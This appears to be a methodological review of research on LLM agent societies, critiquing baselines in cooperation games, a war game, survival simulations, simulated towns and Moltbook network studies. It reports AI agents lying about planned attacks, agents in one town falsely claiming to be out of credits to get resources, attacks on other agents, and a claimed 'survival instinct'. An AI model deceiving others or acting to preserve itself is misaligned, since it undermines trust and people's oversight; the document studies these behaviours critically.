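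Population size may explain part of the disagreement. Huynh and colleagues calculated which of their five models would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, all at one table, selection favored Qwen, which paid the least, and at a risk of 90% the groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if a model were chosen at random. In a population of 30 with changing tables, selection at moderate and high risk favored Gemini, which almost always paid its exact share. The shift occurred at a population of only seven or eight. These calculations treat each model as a strategy with measured payoffs, so selection can raise or lower cooperation even if no agent reconsiders its behavior.

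Vallinder and Hughes also took part in a June 2026 follow-up led by Luis Celiktemel. Huynh and colleagues report that prompts evolved under competition between individuals collapsed into defection, while those evolved under competition between groups stayed cooperative.

### A war game with randomly sampled rules

Few studies run simple agents in the same environment as LLM agents. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* does so in a game where 20 agents build industry and weapons, attack their neighbors and draw on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. The LLM agents all run GPT-5 mini, and their prompt falsely states that green industry can restore the biosphere.

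The researchers drew the rule-based agents' preferences at random, using seven numbers for production and three for attack. For each LLM experiment, they selected the 1% of rule-based simulations whose resource levels over time and attack rates were closest to the experiment's. These simulations reproduced the broad trends but not the differences between prompt conditions.

Choosing the best 1% of random rules fits ten numbers to the data, so a close match is not very surprising. A harder test would choose the rules at one starting level of the biosphere and check whether they still match at another. The rule-based agents' failure to reproduce the prompt effects is also partly a result of their design. For example, the share of runs ending in extinction fell from 40% to 7% when LLM agents could announce planned attacks. The rule-based agents cannot make or react to announcements, so their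 failure to reproduce this drop does not show that it requires a language model.

The main finding about lying has no baseline. LLM agents acted differently from their announcements 44% of the time without permission to lie, and 65% of the time with it. If an agent with five neighbors flipped one coin to decide whether to announce an attack and another to decide whether to make one, and picked each target at random, its announcements would be false 70% of the time. An agent following a simple rule could also be counted as lying without any intent to deceive. If it announces its best target and then chooses the best target again next turn, its announcement is false whenever the best target has changed.

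The types of false announcement are more informative than the total. The coin-flipping agent would promise peace and then attack in 25% of cases, while the LLM agents did so in only 0.4% to 2%. The LLM agents may have been reluctant to break promises of peace, or they may have rarely made them. The share of peace promises they broke would help distinguish these explanations.

### Fighting over the last energy

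Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed LLM agents in a grid world modeled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation with rule-based agents. The LLM agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill other agents for their energy. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with a random walk and found that the agents made more long-distance moves. They did not use random agents as a baseline for sharing, reproduction or attacks, the behaviors about which they draw their boldest conclusions.

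GPT-4o-mini agents multiplied exponentially when energy was plentiful, which Masumori and Ikegami interpret as a possible reproductive drive. But the prompt lists reproduction among the available actions, so agents that picked actions at random would also multiply if they found enough energy.

In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and several other models never attacked. Staying still uses one unit per turn, so an agent can last about 20 turns. An agent that ignored its partner and had a 10% chance of attacking each turn would attack at least once in 88% of trials of that length. Compared with this agent, GPT-4o is not unusually aggressive, but the models that never attacked show clear restraint.

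Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. All the reported rates are multiples of one sixth, which fits six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one, a difference that chance would produce about 8% of the time.

The poisoned-path experiment has a better control. Agents had to fetch a treasure by a safe route in some trials and through an area the prompt described as deadly in others. GPT-4o complied in every trial on the safe route and in a third of trials on the deadly one, so it responded to the danger. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time on both. GPT-4o's refusals do not require a survival instinct, because a rule to avoid anything labeled deadly would produce them.

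### Five artificial towns

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran a much richer simulation, with more than 40 locations, over 120 tools and a town hall where agents could propose and vote on laws. Five towns of ten agents each ran for 15 days. They differed only in the underlying model:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes, 58 proposals |
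| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence, all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, no votes |
| All four models | 3 | Many crimes early on, then few |

The researchers ran each town several times and report that the broad outcomes were consistent, but they give figures for only one run of each and make no statistical or causal claims. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it cannot show whether the towns' politics or cooperation exceeded what simple agents would produce, because it compared language models only with each other.

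In the Claude town, 98% of votes were in favor. A program that approved everything would vote almost identically, although it could not have written the proposals. Random agents might score higher than the study's agents on several indicators of a healthy society. One indicator measures how evenly agents use 20 relationship labels, such as "rival" or "best friend". The highest score was 0.81, in the mixed town, while agents that picked labels at random would score close to 0.95. Random wandering and tool use would also raise the scores for exploring the town and its tools.

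Agents running Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% when they lived with other models in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the surrounding agents restrained them. However, the mixed town had only two or three agents per model, and one Grok agent committed nine of the ten recorded Grok violations. The Grok town also lasted only four days, so the two rates cover different stages of a town's existence.

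Agents in the Claude town committed no crimes, but they falsely told others that they had run out of credits, usually while asking for some. The researchers confirmed 18 such cases from account records, more than in any other town. Counting only crimes would have made the Claude agents look the most cooperative.

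## Whether agent social networks show social influence

Unlike the artificial towns, Moltbook has no experimenter in charge. It opened in late January 2026, and more than 100,000 agents have posted on it. It works like Reddit, with topical forums called "submolts". The agents run on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers. A timer called the "heartbeat" regularly wakes each agent, which fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026).

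Within days, agents on Moltbook appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, inventing a secret language and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", according to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open. The data showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled its claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent.

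An agent has social influence if it changes what other agents do. Researchers have looked for this influence in who replies to whom, and in what agents write after receiving votes or commenting on a post. Either pattern could also come from the people who run the agents or from Moltbook's instructions to agents.

### Rewiring the reply network

In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) collected the posts available on February 2 and drew a link from each commenter to the agent it answered. The resulting network had 17,417 agents and 161,320 links.

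The null model is the same network rewired at random, with the kind of swap ecologists use. The computer picks two links, say from A to B and from C to D, and exchanges their targets, so that A now replies to D and C replies to B. Each agent keeps the same number of outgoing and incoming links.

| Feature | Real network compared with rewired networks |
|---|---|
| Clustering (how often two agents with a common partner also have a link) | Much higher |
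| Assortativity (tendency of well-connected agents to link to one another) | More negative |
| Modularity (how far links stay within communities) | Higher |
| Inequality in community size | Lower |
| Groups of three agents without any links | More common |
| Nearly all groups of three with at least one link | Rarer |
| Share of agents in the largest connected part | About the same |

Attention in the network is also concentrated, with the top 10% of agents receiving nearly half of all incoming links. Rewiring cannot test whether this concentration is unusual, because it preserves each agent's number of incoming links.

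Other studies interpret popularity without a suitable baseline. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a link between agents' follower counts and their "karma", a score based on votes, and concludes that agents "do not merely follow others at random". But random voting and following could produce the same link, because older accounts have had more time to accumulate both. If every agent receives five random votes and two random followers a day, an agent has 50 votes and 20 followers after ten days, while a newcomer has five and two after its first day.

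Time on the site matters a great deal. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found that the earliest quarter of posting agents received 1,692 votes on average, against 1.9 for the latest quarter, though they caution that the latest arrivals had much less time to collect votes. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, found a similar concentration among 39,924 users and suggest that basic interaction mechanisms might produce it. If so, the existence of hubs is weak evidence about agents' social judgment.

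### Structure that comes from threads

Hou and Ji's rewiring lets any agent reply to any other, but real agents can reply only to posts they come across. If 1,000 agents are divided among 50 forums of 20, and each pair within a forum has a 40% chance of forming a link, clustering is 40%. Rewiring across the whole site would reduce it to about 0.7%, so the original network would look highly organized even though agents choose partners at random within their forum.

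In one of Price and colleagues' networks, two agents are linked if they posted in the same forum, so every forum is a fully connected cluster by definition. After the researchers removed forums with more than 100 members, the remaining 804 agents fell into 99 communities with a modularity of 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. Agents in small, separate forums would score this high even if they never read one another's posts.

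A better null model would preserve what agents could see at the time. It would need two kinds of shuffle:

- **Replies to comments:** keep the thread, the time and the agent replying, and choose a new target at random from the messages already in that thread.
- **Comments on posts:** exchange commenters between posts that appeared in the same forum within a few minutes of each other.

The second shuffle is essential because 93.8% of the comments in Ning Li's data reply directly to a post. Moving these comments around within a thread would change nothing, since they all reply to the post's author. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median post received its first comment after 55 seconds, so the time windows also have to be short.

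If clustering remained above this baseline, agents might be seeking out particular partners. Otherwise, shared topics and timing would be enough to explain the clustering. But the shuffle would hide any influence on which threads agents enter, such as when an agent joins a thread because it recognizes an author.

### High clustering but few triangles

Hou and Ji report unusually high clustering but unusually few closed triads, which are groups of three agents that are all linked to one another. These findings seem to conflict, since clustering measures how common closed triads are.

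The researchers measured clustering in the full network, ignoring the direction of links, but counted triads in a directed network of 5,000 randomly sampled agents. A sample of that size keeps, on average, about 8% of the full network's links and 2% of its triangles.

The triad counts also have a problem. If the number of links is fixed, more empty triads must mean more of some denser kind. For example, with four agents and two links, A–B and C–D, each of the four possible triads contains one link. If the links are A–B and A–C instead, one triad is empty and another contains both links. Hou and Ji found more empty triads than expected and fewer of nearly all other kinds, but they don't name any denser kind that was more common.

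Sampling might explain this. A sample of 5,000 agents contains about 13,300 links on average, but a sample that misses a few hubs contains fewer. If the samples from the rewired networks had more links than the sample from the real network, almost every connected triad would look rare in the real network. Counting triads in the full network, or using the same sampled agents before and after rewiring, would reduce this risk.

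The definition of clustering matters too. Hou and Ji call their measure the average clustering coefficient but give the formula for global clustering, which can differ greatly from the average across agents. Suppose a hub is linked to 20 agents, who also form ten linked pairs among themselves. Each of the 20 has two partners, the hub and one other agent, who are linked to each other, so each agent's individual clustering is 100%. The average over all 21 agents is about 95%, but global clustering is only 14% because most pairs of the hub's partners are not linked.

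A similar gap appears in early Moltbook data. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports a global clustering coefficient of 0.043 and an average local clustering coefficient of 0.470. A typical agent's partners are fairly likely to reply to one another, but the many partners of a hub seldom do.

### Short paths and shallow threads

Holtz analyzed Moltbook's first three and a half days, which included 6,159 active agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The reply network looked like a "small world", in which agents form tightly connected groups but any two agents are only a few steps apart, here 2.91 on average.

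Random links would produce almost the same distance. For a random network with N agents and k partners per agent, it is roughly

ln N / ln k = ln 5,981 / ln 21.1 = 2.85

Holtz therefore treats short paths as weak evidence of social interaction and looks at conversations instead. Only 6.5% of comments received a reply, and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. Zerhoudi and colleagues found similarly flat threads over 40 days, with 91.4% of authors never returning to the discussions under their own posts.

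Estimates of reciprocity, the share of links that the other agent returns, vary more. Holtz reports 19.7%, Zerhoudi and colleagues report 3.3%, and Ning Li and Price and colleagues each report about 1%. Part of the gap comes from how they define a link. If B comments on A's post and A replies under that comment, Holtz counts the link as returned. Ning Li and Price and colleagues count only comments on another agent's posts, so A would have to comment on one of B's posts to return the link.

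Zerhoudi and colleagues give reciprocity rates of 22% to 60% for human platforms, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also finds weaker reciprocity on Moltbook than on Reddit. But reciprocity that is low by human standards can still be far above chance. Only 0.2% of the possible links in Holtz's network exist, so if agents replied to one another at random, they would return about 0.2% of links. Hubs and shared threads would raise this figure somewhat. A null model that accounts for both could show whether agents preferentially reply to those who replied to them.

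### Do votes and conversations change what agents write?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested influence more directly by comparing each agent's posts before and after it received votes or commented on another post. The paper represented each post as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. Two embeddings have a similarity near 1 if the posts mean nearly the same thing and near 0 if they are unrelated.

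For votes, they took ten consecutive posts by one agent and averaged the embeddings of the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved toward the successful ones. Their measure is equivalent to

net progress = (similarity of next posts to top posts − similarity of next posts to bottom posts) − (the same difference for the current posts)

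As a baseline, they shuffled the scores among the ten current posts.

In the second test, the researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post, and the 20 it wrote after, with the post it had commented on. They then repeated the measurement with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on. This accounts for subjects that many agents take up at once.

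In both tests, the results centered on zero and almost completely overlapped the baseline. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that agents interact "without influence" and that their writing mainly reflects their model or initial prompt.

### Could the tests have detected weak influence?

Overlapping histograms can hide a real effect. Suppose an agent has written five posts on each of two unrelated subjects, and its top three posts are all about one subject and its bottom three about the other. If votes have no effect, it chooses a subject by coin flip for each of its next ten posts. Net progress then averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.40. If votes raise the chance of choosing the popular subject to 55%, the average rises to 0.13, but the two histograms still overlap by 87%.

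With 1,000 independent sets of posts, the average would have a standard error of about 0.013, so an effect of 0.13 would be easy to detect. Moltbook has enough posts for a sensitive test, but Li, Li and Zhou report only histograms, without an average effect or a confidence interval. Their results make strong influence of this kind unlikely, but they don't show how small any such influence must be.

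Noisy votes make the test less sensitive. In a later archive of 3.1 million posts, the median score was 0. When most of an agent's posts have the same score, the choice of top and bottom posts is partly arbitrary, and shuffling the scores changes little.

The comment test can miss brief influence. If commenting on a post leads an agent to write one post on the same subject, with a similarity of 0.6 to the original instead of the usual 0.1, the average over 20 posts rises by only 0.025. Agents may also comment on posts close to what they have just been writing about. As they move on to other subjects, their similarity to the post falls, which could cancel out a small influence. Similarity to a random substitute post would not fall in this way, so a fairer substitute would be a post just as similar to the agent's recent writing.

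Both tests also leave out most agents. An agent needs 20 posts for the vote test and 40 to fill both windows of the comment test, but 95% of the users in Sodano and colleagues' data had 21 or fewer.

Li, Li and Zhou also found that the most active agents' writing changed least between the first and second halves of their history. Random variation alone would produce this pattern. If an agent never changes and any two of its posts have an average similarity of ρ, the expected similarity between two halves of n posts each is about

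nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, an unchanging agent would appear to drift by 0.32 if each half contained five posts, and by 0.04 if each contained 50. The stability of Moltbook's average content is also weak evidence that a society has stabilized, since averages over thousands of posts hardly change even if every agent writes independently.

An agent without memory can still react to a message it is reading, but lasting influence probably requires memory. Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents have any. Li, Li and Zhou list the platform as having agent-level memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say its agents remember nothing between sessions.

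### Immediate reactions

Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, looked for such reactions. They used a language model to label almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive, then shuffled the labels of the replies:

| Reply to a negative message | Real data | Shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
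| Negative | 29.7% | 19.6% |
| Neutral | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| Positive | 17.0% | 26.7% |

Negative messages receive more negative replies and fewer positive ones than they would by chance. Most replies to them are neutral, and the researchers emphasize this as evidence that agents "neutralise" negativity. But negative messages receive just as many neutral replies in the shuffled data, so agents need not be calming anyone down.

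The 10-point difference on Moltbook could come from influence or from shared subject matter, because the shuffle covered the entire platform. Suppose 40% of messages are negative in one forum and 10% in another of the same size, and agents ignore the tone of the messages they reply to. Then 25% of all replies are negative, but 34% of replies to negative messages are, because most negative messages come from the first forum. This 9-point difference is almost as large as the one on Moltbook, even though no agent influenced another's tone. Shuffling replies within each thread would remove much of this effect.

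The researchers found no sign that moods carried over to the next day. The sentiment of posts had a correlation of 0.55 with the sentiment of comments on the same day and 0.54 with the sentiment of comments a day later.

*MoltNet* (2026) reports stronger influence after following 148,000 agents for a month. Early hostile posts increased conflict in later replies, and agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. Their writing then moved away from the personality they had declared. This does not directly contradict Li, Li and Zhou, who measured whether agents moved toward their own successful posts. An agent could post more often, or drift from its declared personality, without imitating its successful posts. Busy agents have more chances to receive upvotes, so the increase in posting needs a comparison with equally busy agents whose posts did not receive many.

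### Joining a community or adapting to it

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed Moltbook for 100 days and examined 42 forums in detail. Posts became less alike across these forums as a whole, but they became significantly more alike within 12 of the forums and less alike within eight others. The average difference in vocabulary between forums rose by about a third.

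Agents that stayed for at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not become more similar to one another. However, newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they joined, with an average similarity of 0.47 to its content, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other forum. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that forums develop their own language mainly by attracting and keeping suitable agents. This supports Li, Li and Zhou's finding that individual agents hardly adapt.

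But a first post may not show what an agent was like before it arrived. An agent posting in a cybersecurity forum will probably write about cybersecurity, and it may have just read the forum. Public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' similarity to their forum. Li, Han and colleagues take this as evidence that sorting goes beyond stated interests, but agents that adapt immediately to what they read could also produce this result. Comparing posts by the same agent in different forums would help distinguish sorting from immediate adaptation.

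The researchers also found that posts typical of their forum received higher scores. The association vanished when they shuffled scores within each forum, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the association is small. If a post's similarity to its forum is 0.1 higher, its score plus one is about 3% higher. Agents with typical posts also stayed only about two days longer on average.

A matched control also weakened a claim about Moltbook's influence on future models. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on Moltbook posts, and its score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21.4%, so most of the drop was not specific to text written by agents.

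### Who was behind the posts?

Even a clear pattern of influence might come from people. A person who controls a hundred agents can make them discuss the same subject or answer one another. Price and colleagues found a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano. A single promoter could have created all 14 accounts.

Ning Li tried to separate human-directed agents from autonomous ones by their timing. The idea is that an agent woken by a timer posts at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent at irregular moments. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

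CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

Ning Li's data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Of those agents, 9,838 had posted the required five times. Ning Li classifies the 15.3% of this group with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous.

A simple program shows why these thresholds are unreliable. If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability q each time, its CoV is √(1 − q), which is below 0.5 only if q is above 0.75. Ning Li assumes that agents wake every four hours or more, but Zerhoudi and colleagues give a default of 30 minutes. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and posts five times a day on average has a CoV of 0.95 without any human involvement.

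A single interruption can raise an otherwise regular agent's CoV above 1. If an agent posts every four hours but one of its 20 intervals lasts 44 hours, its CoV is about 1.5. Ning Li reports a 44-hour shutdown of the whole platform, and the method excludes only intervals shorter than one second. The method can also err in the other direction, because a person can easily write a script that posts an advertisement every hour.

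Ning Li checks the method mainly against the shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Ning Li interprets as people returning first. But elsewhere, *The Moltbook Illusion* attributes a burst of regular posting after the restart to autonomous agents returning before people did. The shutdown dates are also inconsistent. The stated start and end are 68 hours apart, and Price and colleagues counted 7,899 posts on February 2, when the site was supposedly offline.

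Ning Li also traced six viral themes to their earliest posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Only four of the six original authors had posted often enough to be classified. If 15.3% of agents count as autonomous, four authors picked at random would include no autonomous agents 51% of the time.

Ning Li takes the themes' decline after the shutdown as further evidence of human direction. Posts about consciousness, for example, fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. But the phrase "my human", which Ning Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions, fell even more sharply, from 17.2% to 4.4%. A theme's decline is therefore not enough to show that people promoted it.

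The evidence of human control is much stronger for four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the study. Almost all their activity took place on one day, and when two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their comments varied more than those of typical agents, so a search for repeated text could have missed these accounts.

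Moltbook's instructions are another possible explanation for what looks like social influence, because a change to them can alter the behavior of thousands of agents at once without the agents influencing one another. The phrase "my human," which Holtz suggested had emerged as a cultural norm, appears in the file that tells agents how to use the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of such files to identify six changes over 40 days. New posting limits changed behavior immediately, but agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in their checklist.

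Researchers could resolve some of this uncertainty by running their own agents. They could leave some on the timer and prompt others by hand, then check whether Ning Li's method can distinguish the two groups. They could also give randomly chosen posts an extra upvote and test whether it changes what their authors write next. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment of this kind on a human platform, in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.
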